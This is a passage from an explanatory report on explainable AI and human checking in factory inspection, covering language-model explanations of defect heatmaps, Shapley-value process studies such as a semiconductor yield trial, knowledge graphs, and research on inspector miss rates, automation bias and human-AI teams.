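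Planners need context more than instructions. In *Enriching Artificial Intelligence Explanations with Knowledge Fragments*, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2022) translated the important variables in demand forecasts for a car-industry supplier into general concepts such as "car sales", then added related news stories. At least 95% of the top-ranked stories were relevant, but only 30% to 38% were distinct, so planners would have seen many repeats. The automatic matching also linked the Purchasing Managers' Index, an economic indicator, to managers in Gaelic games. A planner would notice that error but could easily miss subtler ones.

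### Explanations written by language models

A language model could write all three versions of the alarm in seconds and then answer the operator's questions. *XEdgeAI* (2024) describes an industrial inspection system that combines heatmaps with a vision-language model for a similar purpose. Text from language models is usually clear and sounds confident, whether or not it is right.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested the effect of such text on 128 people recruited online. They saw seven explanations, including a heatmap of a circuit board from the Siemens research, both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The language model had received the picture and some background about the task. With the text, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust in the prediction 0.26 points higher. Understanding improved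 most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and Truss and colleagues did not test whether anybody made better decisions. The circuit-board text also quoted the accuracy gain from the Siemens experiment, because the researchers had asked the language model for such figures. That gain is a good reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it is not evidence about the board in the picture. If text raises trust equally for right and wrong predictions, it will make inspectors worse at catching the wrong ones.

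The text was careful to explain that the heatmap showed where the anomaly was, not why it had occurred. Other texts may not make this distinction. Suppose a heatmap is bright near the rim of a cap and a language model writes, "The cap has a flow line because the mould was too cold." The detector had only pixels to work from, with no information about the mould. The language model added the cause from its general knowledge of plastics. That cause may be correct, but it is a guess about the factory, not an account of the detector's calculation. If the heatmap highlights a region that did not drive the detector's result, the language model will describe the wrong region just as fluently.

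The problem remains when one vision-language model both inspects the cap and explains the verdict. The model generates its explanation as text, like any other answer, so the explanation may not match the computation that led to the verdict. Engineers can also test this explanation by editing the image. If the model still rejects the cap after an engineer digitally removes the scratch mentioned in the explanation, the scratch was at most part of the reason.

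Scoring the quality of explanations may also help. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) rates explanations from vision-language models on visual fidelity (whether the details match the picture) and contrastiveness (whether they support the chosen answer over the alternatives). On one set of questions about photographs, showing people the two scores multiplied together raised their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%. The scores would expose an invented scratch but not a real one that the model missed.

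In a factory, it is safer for ordinary software to fill in the temperatures, times and probabilities, and for the language model to supply only the wording. Any suggested cause should be labelled "possible cause" and come from a list that process engineers have approved. To test whether the language model uses the heatmaps, the plant can swap them within 50 pairs of caps and have the model explain each cap again. If most of the explanations still describe the same defect in the same place, the model is not using the heatmaps, and inspectors should not see its explanations.

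## Turning model results into knowledge about the process

An explanation of a single alarm helps an operator decide what to do with a batch of caps, while explanations of thousands of parts can help engineers find out why the plant makes defective caps. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes these two uses and points out that studying the process behind the data requires robust and consistent explanations. Such study also takes more work from people, because a pattern in a model is only a reason to suspect a cause.

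### From a pattern to a change in production

1. Engineers combine the explanations of many parts. Shapley values, which divide a prediction between the process variables, can be positive or negative. If mould temperature adds 0.20 to the predicted defect probability of one cap and subtracts 0.20 from that of another, the plain average is zero, although temperature clearly matters. Engineers therefore drop the signs before averaging, which gives 0.20.
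2. They turn the strongest patterns into hypotheses that a test could disprove. "Temperature is important" is too vague. "Flow lines will become rarer if the mould stays above 57 °C" is specific enough.
3. Process engineers judge each hypothesis. They ask whether the supposed cause comes before the defect, how it could physically produce it, what else changed at the same time and whether the plant can do anything about it.
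4. The plant runs a controlled trial, in which it changes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same.
5. Somebody records the hypothesis, the conditions and the result, even if the trial failed. Otherwise the next engineer who sees the same pattern may run the same trial again.

An easy check after step 1 is to train a second type of model on the same data. If the two models rank the variables very differently, the ranking probably reflects the model more than the process.

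### How a model can blame the weather

Suppose the cap plant finds flow lines on 2.1% of caps on humid days and 0.7% on dry days. A model with data on humidity but not on the resin will predict more flow lines in humid weather. Its Shapley values will correctly show that the prediction depends on humidity, and the plant may decide to buy a dehumidifier. But a supplier had delivered a poor batch of resin, batch B, at the start of a humid spell, and the plant used most of it during those weeks:

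| | Resin batch A | Resin batch B | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry days | 0.5% (45 days) | 2.5% (5 days) | 0.7% |
| Humid days | 0.5% (10 days) | 2.5% (40 days) | 2.1% |

With either resin, the defect rate is the same in dry and humid weather, so the dehumidifier would have achieved nothing.

An engineer can make this table only if the plant recorded which resin batch it used each day. Even with those records, the engineer may not be able to separate the effect of the resin from that of humidity. If the plant had used batch B only on humid days and batch A only on dry ones, two of the four cells would be empty. Adding the resin batch to the model would not help, because the model could predict equally well from either variable.

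A trial can fill all four cells on purpose. Over a week, the plant makes 20 runs of 500 caps on one machine, with five runs for each combination of resin and humidity:

| | Dry air | Humid air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resin A | 12 of 2,500 | 13 of 2,500 | 25 of 5,000 |
| Resin B | 62 of 2,500 | 64 of 2,500 | 126 of 5,000 |
| Total | 74 of 5,000 | 77 of 5,000 | 151 of 10,000 |

Defects rise by 3 in humid air and by 101 with resin B. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √151, or 12. The humidity result is therefore what one would expect if humidity had no effect, while the resin result is more than eight times the typical chance difference, too large to attribute to luck.

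The runs should be in random order. If all the runs with resin B came on Thursday, a worn tool or a different machine setter that day could explain the result. Testing all four combinations of resin and humidity shows whether the two causes work together. If only resin B in humid air had produced many flow lines, the plant could probably have kept using that resin after drying it.

### A field study in a semiconductor factory

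The best evidence that this approach can work in production comes from Lenzburg in Switzerland, where Hitachi ABB Power Grids makes high-power semiconductors. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, looked for the production steps that lowered the yield, which is the share of chips that pass the final electrical test. (Senoner was also the first author of the later heatmap experiment at Siemens.)

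The company supplied records of 1,197 production batches, or about 1.8 million chips. Each batch went through 200 steps and had 3,614 recorded values, such as gas flow, layer thickness and the number of scratches. To keep its true yield secret, the company rescaled it so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100. The average batch scored 82.1.

Simple statistics revealed little, as only one of the 3,614 values had a correlation with yield stronger than 0.25. Looking at one value at a time can miss a problem that arises only when a batch goes through two particular machines, so the researchers trained a model that combines many small decision trees. Its average error on 240 batches it had not trained on was 6.2 points, compared with 9.1 for guessing the average yield every time.

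They then calculated the importance of each production step *k*:

Θ_k = Σ_j (1/*M*) Σ_i |φ_ij|

Here φ_ij is the Shapley value of recorded value *j* for batch *i*, *M* is the number of batches, and the outer sum covers all the values from step *k*. Of the 200 steps, 159 scored below 0.1. An implantation step, which adds impurities to the silicon to change its conductivity, scored highest, at 4.18. An etching step, which removes material, was second, at 2.30. A different type of model produced almost the same ranking.

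The researchers chose only these two steps because the company had agreed to test two changes. Nobody could set the recorded values in these steps directly, but the process engineers suggested that the values might depend on which machine did the work, so the possible change in each step was to prefer one machine over the others. To compare machines, the researchers summed each batch's Shapley values for the step and averaged these totals by machine. The best implantation machine raised the predicted yield by 2.4 points on average, while the other two lowered it by 11.4 and 13.4. The best of the four etching machines raised it by 1.6 points and the worst lowered it by 13.5.

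For the trial, the company divided 24 wafers from a new production batch into four groups of six. All of them went through identical machines except in the two chosen steps. The rescaled yields were:

| | Worst implantation machine | Best implantation machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst etching machine | 38.2 | 50.6 |
| Best etching machine | 85.7 | 86.0 |

The choice of etching machine made a large difference. The better implantation machine added 12.4 points when the etching was bad but only 0.3 when it was good, which is at most about one chip in a group of 372. Senoner and colleagues explain that a chip can be ruined only once, so the two effects cannot simply be added together. The model had ranked implantation first because the bad implantation machines had handled more of the past batches. An importance score therefore helps engineers decide where to look, but it does not predict how much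 a change will improve the results.

The improvement from 38.2 to 86.0 also exaggerates the benefit to the company, because it compares the worst pair of machines with the best. Compared with the average past batch, the gain was about 4 points, which the company reported as a 21.7% reduction in yield loss. At a plant with a 90% yield, such a reduction would raise the yield to about 92.2%. The 4-point gain is much less certain than the difference between the etching machines, because it compares six wafers with the historical average, and half of the past batches had already scored above 85.5.

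After the trial, production experts at the company suggested physical reasons for the results. The two bad implantation machines tended to shed particles onto the wafers, and one type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched each wafer in four places. The company can use this knowledge beyond this model. It can still use the bad machines for other steps, where they have little effect on yield, and an engineer who buys the next etching machine knows to check the loading mechanism.

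The company then applied the method to another chip whose low yield nobody could explain. The model pointed to two etching steps, neither of which the company's usual tools had identified, as the company confirmed. Engineers changed both steps, and yield loss was 51.3% lower in July and August 2020 than from February to June. This comparison had no control group, so other changes that summer may have contributed.

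### Would it work in another factory?

Semiconductor plants suit this method unusually well because they are highly automated, track every product through every step, and have costly defects. Senoner and colleagues expect the method to work less well where people do much of the work by hand, or where problems come from a supplier's material that nobody measures. It would have failed at the powder metallurgy company that could not track individual parts.

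The method also cannot find a cause that never varies. If an oven has always been too hot, the records contain no parts from a cooler oven for comparison. Engineers have to change the temperature deliberately to see its effect.

It is also unclear how much of the success was due to Shapley values. The method did better than linear models and a decision tree, but a plain table of average yield by machine, which a plant can make in an afternoon, might also have exposed the loader that caused the scratches.

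Later controlled trials of this kind are hard to find. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* reports a fall in the defect rate of car windshield mouldings from 1.00% to 0.21% or 0.13%, depending on the model. These figures were calculated from 2020 records, not measured on a machine running the recommended settings. Each model also detected only 15 of the 40 defective parts in the test set, so it is an unreliable guide to what caused the defects in the other 25.

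Newer systems try to rule out impossible causes before an engineer sees them. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Bosch is introducing at one of its plants. Algorithms work out from the data which variables could influence which others, and rules from domain experts block links that make no physical sense. For example, a measurement late in a grinding process cannot have caused one at an earlier stage. The software then ranks the possible chains of causes for an anomaly, and operators can review and correct the results. It completed its tasks successfully about 98% of the time, but the scoring covered planning, tool use and cooperation between its parts, so it does not prove that the software found the right cause. In the humidity example, the rules would allow both explanations, since damp air and bad resin could each plausibly cause flow lines.

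### Connecting facts from different systems

The engineer who suspected the resin needed data from several departments. A knowledge graph makes such connections easier by storing information as short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Cap batch 512 | has defect | flow lines |
| Cap batch 512 | contains | resin batch B |
| Resin batch B | came from | supplier X |

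The first fact might come from the inspection system, the second from production and the third from purchasing. Software can find out which supplier's resin is in caps with flow lines by following the links from the defect to the cap batch, the resin and the supplier. The result is still only a pattern, since Supplier X may also have delivered the resin in most of the good caps.

*Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* (Krause, Paulheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the European project Teaming.AI used knowledge graphs in three factories. At an injection moulding plant, a vision model inspects the parts first, and the software prompts an operator to check rejected or uncertain ones. The graph stores the operator's verdict with the machine settings.

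The second factory, a car-industry supplier, wanted to find better settings for its moulding machines. Its operators had relied on experience to infer the cause of a defect from its type and its position on the part. The project added the company's instructions for adjusting the machines to the graph, along with its tables that list how a process can fail, why and with what effect. An operator who sees a defect can then look up likely causes and the settings to try.

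In the third, cameras follow workers as they mill large metal parts for wind turbines, and the system estimates the strain on their joints and muscles. Shift managers receive the results to discuss at daily meetings, and the workers' comments help correct the system.

The researchers' main advice is to build the graph one use at a time, adding only facts that somebody needs and leaving raw sensor data in ordinary databases. A single graph of the whole factory would require a large investment before it produced anything useful. They also found it hard to keep the facts consistent as production changed, and to coordinate experts with different interests. Another problem was that a graph of the planned process does not show what people did. If the plan says an inspector checks every rejected part, the graph also needs a record of each check. The paper reports no measured effect on defects, settings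 or injuries, so it is more useful as a guide to building such a system than as evidence that one is worth building.

### Reviewing what the software finds

Once a plant has connected its data, software can search it continuously for patterns, but people have to decide which patterns deserve attention. Chethan (2026), in *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads*, describes such a system, developed at Siemens Digital Industries Software. A digital thread is a linked record of a product from its design through production to its use. The system combines data from 11 sources, such as purchasing, design and machine alarms, and runs nine kinds of search on it. One looks for suppliers with high reject rates, and another looks for design changes that were followed by more defects.

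Testing many patterns produces false discoveries. If software tests 200 patterns that do not exist and accepts any with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it will report about ten. The system therefore multiplies each probability by the number of tests. A probability of 0.001 becomes 0.2, so the system rejects that pattern. This correction also removes some real but weak patterns.

Each remaining pattern becomes an "insight card" that lists the evidence, its sources, the estimated cost of the problem and a recommendation. In one example, a new cutting program shortened a machining step from 180 to 158 minutes. Two orders made before the change had no reported quality problems, while two made afterwards had five and three. A reviewer can approve the card, reject it or defer it until more data arrive. The software logs every decision with the reviewer's name and the time.

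A reviewer who rejects a card must write down why. According to Chethan, this discourages people from dismissing inconvenient findings, and the notes could later be used to train software to recognise spurious patterns. The rule is a good idea, but approval requires no note, so a reviewer with many cards to clear can save time by approving them. Requiring a note for either decision would remove that incentive.

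The investigation should also continue after approval. Chethan acknowledges that the system finds only correlations, so it cannot determine whether tool wear, a material batch or an operator's error caused a problem. A plant could add a status such as "approved for trial" and mark a cause as confirmed only after the trial succeeds.

So far the system has run only on simulated data. It found all 16 patterns the developers had planted and raised no false alarms on 49 others it was supposed to ignore. When the developers blocked searches across several sources, it found only 5 of the 16. This shows that linking the data can help, but the developers chose the patterns, and the share that can be found only by linking sources could be very different in a real plant.

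### Collecting and returning workers' know-how

Much of the knowledge in a factory is in manuals that few people open or in the heads of operators. *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on a large language model to help people find this knowledge, and reports a trial of it at a detergent factory.

To answer a question, the software searches the factory's documents for the most relevant passages and gives them to the language model with the question. The model writes an answer from those passages, and the operator can read the passages below the answer. The software keeps answers from official manuals separate from answers based on colleagues' reports, so that nobody confuses the two.

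Workers add knowledge by reporting a problem and asking "why?" repeatedly until they reach its origin. For example, a cap has flow lines because the mould was cold, the mould was cold because a heater had failed, and the heater had failed because water had leaked into its connector. The language model checks the report for gaps in logic and contradictions with earlier reports. An expert operator then reviews it before it enters the collection. Without this review, a plausible but wrong report would be given to other workers as advice.

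Four managers and five operators tried the tool. They generally found it quick and easy to use, but wanted to open the full documents and worried about losing time when it had no answer. One manager warned that a wrong answer could endanger people, a serious concern in a factory that handles chemicals. An operator said it was faster and easier to ask an experienced colleague nearby. That is often true during the day, but at night one operator runs a whole line alone, so the tool may be more useful then.

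The factory considered it too risky to test the tool on a running line, so the study measured opinions, not whether people solved problems faster. The researchers also tested seven language models on 20 questions about factory documents. GPT-4 did best, with 97.5 out of 100 for factual accuracy. Language models have since improved a great deal, but a better model will still give bad advice if the manual is out of date.

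Newer tools do more than search documents. *CausalTrace* (Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lets operators explore possible causes and what-if questions using a knowledge graph. In CausalPulse, an operator types a question and a language model selects which analyses to run and in what order, producing a diagnosis in about a minute. In Chethan's system, a language model chooses from 287 prepared database queries, so the figures in an answer come from the plant's data rather than the model's memory. The model wrote 23 of these queries, and people checked each one before use.

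### What the tools miss, and who controls what they collect

Experienced workers know more than they can write down. A machine setter may hear that a screw is turning unevenly or notice that the resin smells slightly burnt. Asking "why?" five times will not uncover this knowledge if the setter has never put it into words. Reports also cover problems but leave out the small adjustments that prevented others, so a setter who makes a dozen corrections in a shift may report only the one breakdown.

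Holmes, a consultant with almost 30 years in textiles and furniture, argues in the Newsweek opinion piece *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (2026) that a searchable manual cannot preserve everything an experienced worker knows. Holmes recommends giving senior employees time to explain exceptions and check the material, and giving new employees supervised practice. A plant can test how much a written instruction leaves out by having a newcomer follow it while an experienced setter watches and steps in only when necessary. Each intervention shows where the instruction needs another sentence, a photograph or a sound recording, and some will show a skill that the newcomer can learn only by practising.

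Workers may also have good reasons not to share what they know. If a setter is valued for knowing how to rescue a difficult mould, putting that knowledge into a database makes the setter easier to replace. The company controls the database, and the worker usually cannot withdraw the advice.

Data-protection law solves only part of this problem. Krause and colleagues explain that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for processing workers' personal data. It must tell workers who is responsible for the data, what it collects and why, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. Stricter rules apply to health and biometric data, such as those from the posture cameras. But these rules protect workers' personal data, not their know-how. An instruction such as "Dry resin B for four hours before use" contains no personal data once the company has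 removed the name of the person who worked it out.

To make the arrangement fair, the company and its workers therefore have to agree on terms, preferably before the first report is submitted. The agreement could give workers paid time to contribute, credit for their advice if they want it, and the right to correct an entry that others have misunderstood. It should also bar managers from using the reports to judge performance, for the same reason that labelling records should stay out of appraisals. The company has its own reason to want control over the know-how, since using a language model on a supplier's servers may send production secrets there. Kernan Freire and colleagues note that a factory can avoid this by running an open-source model on its own computers. That keeps the know-how inside the company but gives the workers no more say over it.

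## How well people perform as checkers of AI

An inspector who checks a defect detector has to find the defects it missed and recognise its false alarms. Measurements of industrial inspection suggest that people are only moderately good at this. In many jobs they miss at least a fifth of defects, and they tend to miss more when defects are rare, as they are on a well-run line.

### How many defects inspectors miss

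Inspectors who make very simple accept-or-reject decisions can achieve error rates as low as about one in a thousand, according to See, Drury and colleagues in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*. Most inspection is more complex and typically has error rates of 20% to 30%. For machined parts, *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that inspectors find 50% to 80% of defective parts and need considerable training to reach the upper end.

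Inspectors also reject good parts. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapons parts for eight kinds of defect. They caught 85% of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80%, but rejected 35% of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors at the cap plant would catch 85 of the day's 100 defects and scrap 3,465 good caps.

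Signal detection theory separates how well inspectors can tell good parts from bad ones and how ready they are to reject. If *H* is the share of defective parts that they reject and *F* the share of good parts that they reject, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A positive *c* means that the inspector leans towards passing parts, and a negative one means a leaning towards rejecting them. The weapons inspectors had a *d*′ of about 1.4 and a *c* of about −0.3. With the same *d*′ and no leaning, they would have caught only 76% of the defects but rejected 24% of the good parts instead of 35%.

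How well people detect defects depends heavily on how visible the defects are. In *Determining the efficacy of visual inspections at detecting non-biosecurity–compliant goods* (Esfandi, Afsar and colleagues, 2024), 11 people searched bags of 100 model mandarins for small brown marks that stood in for pests. They found over 90% of the large, dark marks but only 9% of the small, pale ones. Over five rounds, they learned to ignore harmless spots, and the share of unmarked fruit they wrongly picked out fell from 6% to 3%, but the share of marks they missed stayed the same.

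Time also affects how many defects people find. In *Evaluation of expert skills in refinery patrol inspection*, experts with a two-minute limit found about 19% to 41% of the defects, though still more than novices did. Experience does not always predict accuracy. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of aircraft engine blades, found inspectors no more accurate than engineers or assembly operators. One inspector found the larger of two defects on a blade and moved on, while an engineer kept looking and found both. See and colleagues report that no set of aptitude tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy among airport baggage screeners. A plant therefore learns more about its inspectors by testing them on parts with known defects than by counting their years of service.

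### Rare defects and long sessions

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity barely changed people's ability to distinguish targets but made them much more willing to answer "absent". For example, an inspector with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 2.5 and no bias toward either answer misses 11% of defects and rejects 11% of good parts. If rarity raises the inspector's bias toward "absent" (*c*) from 0 to 0.75, misses rise to 31% and false rejections fall to 2%.

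Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the average shift may be smaller than the literature suggests. Professionals may also be affected. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers in real breast screening, where 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers in a test set where half the cases did. In the mandarin experiment, inspectors were about equally likely to find a marked fruit whether 1% to 3% or 8% to 10% of the fruit had marks. This is only a partial exception, because both rates are low and the group was small.

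A detector changes how often the person checking it sees defects. Of the 288 caps it flags, 31% are defective. A person has to look for the defects it missed among the 9,712 caps it passes, of which only 0.1% are defective. If inspectors miss 30% of those defects, the chance that the weekly sample of passed caps reveals a bad batch of resin in the first week falls from 86% to about 63%.

Checkers also lose attention over time. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) describes a 1948 experiment in which Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional jumps. Later experiments found that performance on many such tasks declines substantially within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. This decline is less certain in busier jobs, because many of the laboratory tasks are boring and undemanding. See and colleagues cite a recommended two-hour limit for continuous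 visual inspection. There is less evidence on whole factory shifts, but *Analysis of Shift Work System Influence on Visual Inspection Effectiveness*, by Kujawińska, Vogt and Hamrol, names shift work as one of the main organisational factors that make inspection worse.

When automation changes an inspector's job from searching every part to watching a machine do it and making occasional spot checks, See and colleagues expect the inspector's attention to fade more.

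### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by scrapping a good cap because the detector flagged it. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem the machine did not report, such as a crack in a cap that the detector passed.

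*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports one of the experiments closest to inspection. People looked for visual faults in video games with the help of a vision-language model, which substantially improved detection of subtle and multiple defects. But when the model described an image wrongly or misjudged a defect, the testers' accuracy fell significantly. Giving them detailed knowledge about the defects reduced some of the harm, which supports keeping a defect catalogue and boundary samples beside the screen.

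Effort and attitude also influence which AI suggestions people accept. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Their attitude to AI predicted their success better than their demographics did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they thought well of AI. Inspectors are therefore likely to accept more wrong suggestions if they can agree with one click but must fill in a form to disagree.

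People may not notice that they are checking badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, a fault with no visible sign. Participants were often highly confident after missing one. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure improves checking only briefly. People using a detector that rarely fails will see few failures, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) cites research in which people missed more of an automated system's failures as it became more reliable.

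People also make the opposite error and reject good advice. The Siemens workers without heatmaps did this far more often than they accepted bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology experiment in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions with a computer missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from its help and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they could have been. The paper also cites a review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance.

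False alarms are a common cause of this distrust. Most of the caps the detector flags are good, so a reviewer soon learns that its flags are usually wrong and may accept a cap with a faint flow line. The same reviewer can also trust the detector too much when it passes a cap, because hardly any of those caps are defective.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

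| Combination compared with | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

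AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Judging whether a cap is good is a decision task, and the combination did worse on those tasks. It seemed to do better at creating text or images, but only 34 results covered such tasks and the gain was not statistically significant.

Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why relative ability matters. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and the AI was 73% accurate, but together they reached only 69%. On photographs of birds, people were 81% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times.

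"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because a plant must test both on its own parts to know which is better. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the result provides little evidence about other ways to share the work.

Later evidence mostly agrees. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, but the same three researchers found a loss again in newer studies of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, and the researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage.

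The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. These findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the gains.

### When the inspector and the detector miss the same defects

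A second check helps most if it fails on different parts. Suppose the cap plant has an inspector look at all 9,712 passed caps, and this inspector misses 20% of defects overall. If the misses are unrelated to the detector's, the inspector finds 8 of the 10 escapes. But the detector probably missed those caps because their flow lines were faint, and faint flow lines are hard for people too. If the inspector misses 8 of these 10 caps and only 12 of the 90 that the detector caught, the overall miss rate is still 20%:

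| | Unrelated misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the defect | 2 | 8 |
| Only the detector misses it | 8 | 2 |
| Only the inspector misses it | 18 | 12 |
| Neither misses it | 72 | 78 |

At three seconds a cap, the extra inspection takes about eight hours. It finds one more defect an hour if the misses are unrelated, and one every four hours if they overlap. In general, if the detector misses a share *m* of defects and the inspector a share *h*, the share that both miss is

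*mh* + *ρ* √[*m*(1 − *m*) *h*(1 − *h*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Here *ρ* is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The same problem affects repeated manual inspection. The trade publication I-Connect007 cites a quality handbook's estimate that one full visual inspection is about 87% effective, and says that three raise this to 99.7%. That figure roughly assumes that each inspection independently misses 13% of the remaining defects. If the second and third inspections each find only half of the remaining defects, the three together catch about 97%, and more than ten times as many defects get through as the 99.7% figure implies.

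Plants can measure how much a detector's errors overlap with an inspector's by having both judge the same 100 defective parts separately. If they miss the same parts, a different kind of check, such as side lighting, touch or an electrical test, is more useful than a second look. Errors overlapped less in an analysis of over 40,000 medical diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups that combined people and AI beat either alone because people and AI made different mistakes.

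### The Silverline pilot

One of the few reports from a working line comes from Silverline, a kitchen-appliance maker in Turkey. In its inspection cell for extractor hoods, a robot arm moves a camera over each hood and a detector marks suspicious areas on a screen. An operator looks at every marked area and decides whether to accept the hood. A second robot tests functions such as the motor. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* gives these results:

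| | Manual inspection | With the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per hood | 82 s | 61 s |
| Operators at the station | 3 | 1 |
| Confidence in doing the job (self-efficacy) | 5.13 | 4.95 |
| Readiness for new technology | 3.18 | 2.88 |

Operators also reported significantly less mental demand (*p* = 0.005). They felt less time pressure, but that difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.077). In interviews they welcomed the reduced noise and physical effort, but several felt less engaged when the robots took over part of the job and were wary of leaving quality decisions to AI. The project had set a target for performance and job satisfaction, but the reported measure was self-efficacy, which is how capable people feel in a job, not whether they like it.

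The pilot shows that such a cell can run on a real line and save time, but not how well the checking works. The paper doesn't report how many defects the operator and detector together missed, before or after the change, or how many operators answered the questionnaires. It compares the two ways of working without a control group, and the time saved comes from the whole cell, so the detector's share is unclear.

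Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the hoods 82% less often. This lightens their visual workload, as the developers say, but it also makes them less likely to notice a scratch that the detector missed. The station went from three operators to one, although the paper describes the cell as augmenting workers instead of replacing them.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that designs for keeping people in the loop have advanced much further than their validation in the field. They found no publicly documented and validated system that measures workers' condition, adjusts the work in response and lets the workers influence the adjustment. Their survey covers 39 core papers and leaves out companies' unpublished systems, so some factories may have such a system.

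### What can go wrong for the person doing the checking

The most common objection to human oversight is that it can become a formality. A plant can detect this from its own records. Only 31% of flagged caps are defective, so an inspector who confirms 95% of the flags is almost certainly not checking them. When the machine is usually right, a high rate of agreement is harder to interpret, because an inspector could reach it with or without careful checking.

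Oversight can also make inspectors answerable for faults they could not prevent. Rožanec and colleagues noted that people tend to shift responsibility onto machines, but a company can just as easily shift it onto the last person to handle the batch. An inspector who reviews the 288 flagged caps and signs for all 10,000 never sees the 10 defective caps the system missed. It would be fairer to hold the inspector responsible for the caps they examined, provided they had enough time, and whoever chose the threshold responsible for the rest.

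Another worry is that workers may come to depend on automation and lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose problems, as Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) warn in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*. They spent two years working with technology suppliers and manufacturers, but theirs is a position paper without measurements, so it can't show how fast this happens. At the cap plant, an inspector who reviews flagged caps would still see 90 defects a day and stay in practice at judging them. But the inspector could get worse at searching unmarked caps for defects, a skill they would need if the detector broke down.

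Finally, concern about tired inspectors can justify surveillance. The STAR project proposed a model to detect signs of fatigue, and other systems use heart rate, skin temperature or movement. Pereira and colleagues warn that such monitoring can make workers fear for their jobs and privacy if its purpose is unclear. They also describe a fatigue monitor, tested on 43 factory workers, that was much less accurate for demographic groups missing from its training data.

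Most of a fatigue monitor's warnings can also be false. If inspectors are tired 10% of the time, and a monitor detects 80% of tired spells but wrongly flags 10% of alert ones, 53% of its warnings will be false. Measuring attention directly may be no easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, physiological signals varied greatly between people and rarely distinguished good checking from bad in the same person. Shorter sessions for everyone would address fatigue without collecting data about workers' bodies.

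### Do the proposed remedies work?

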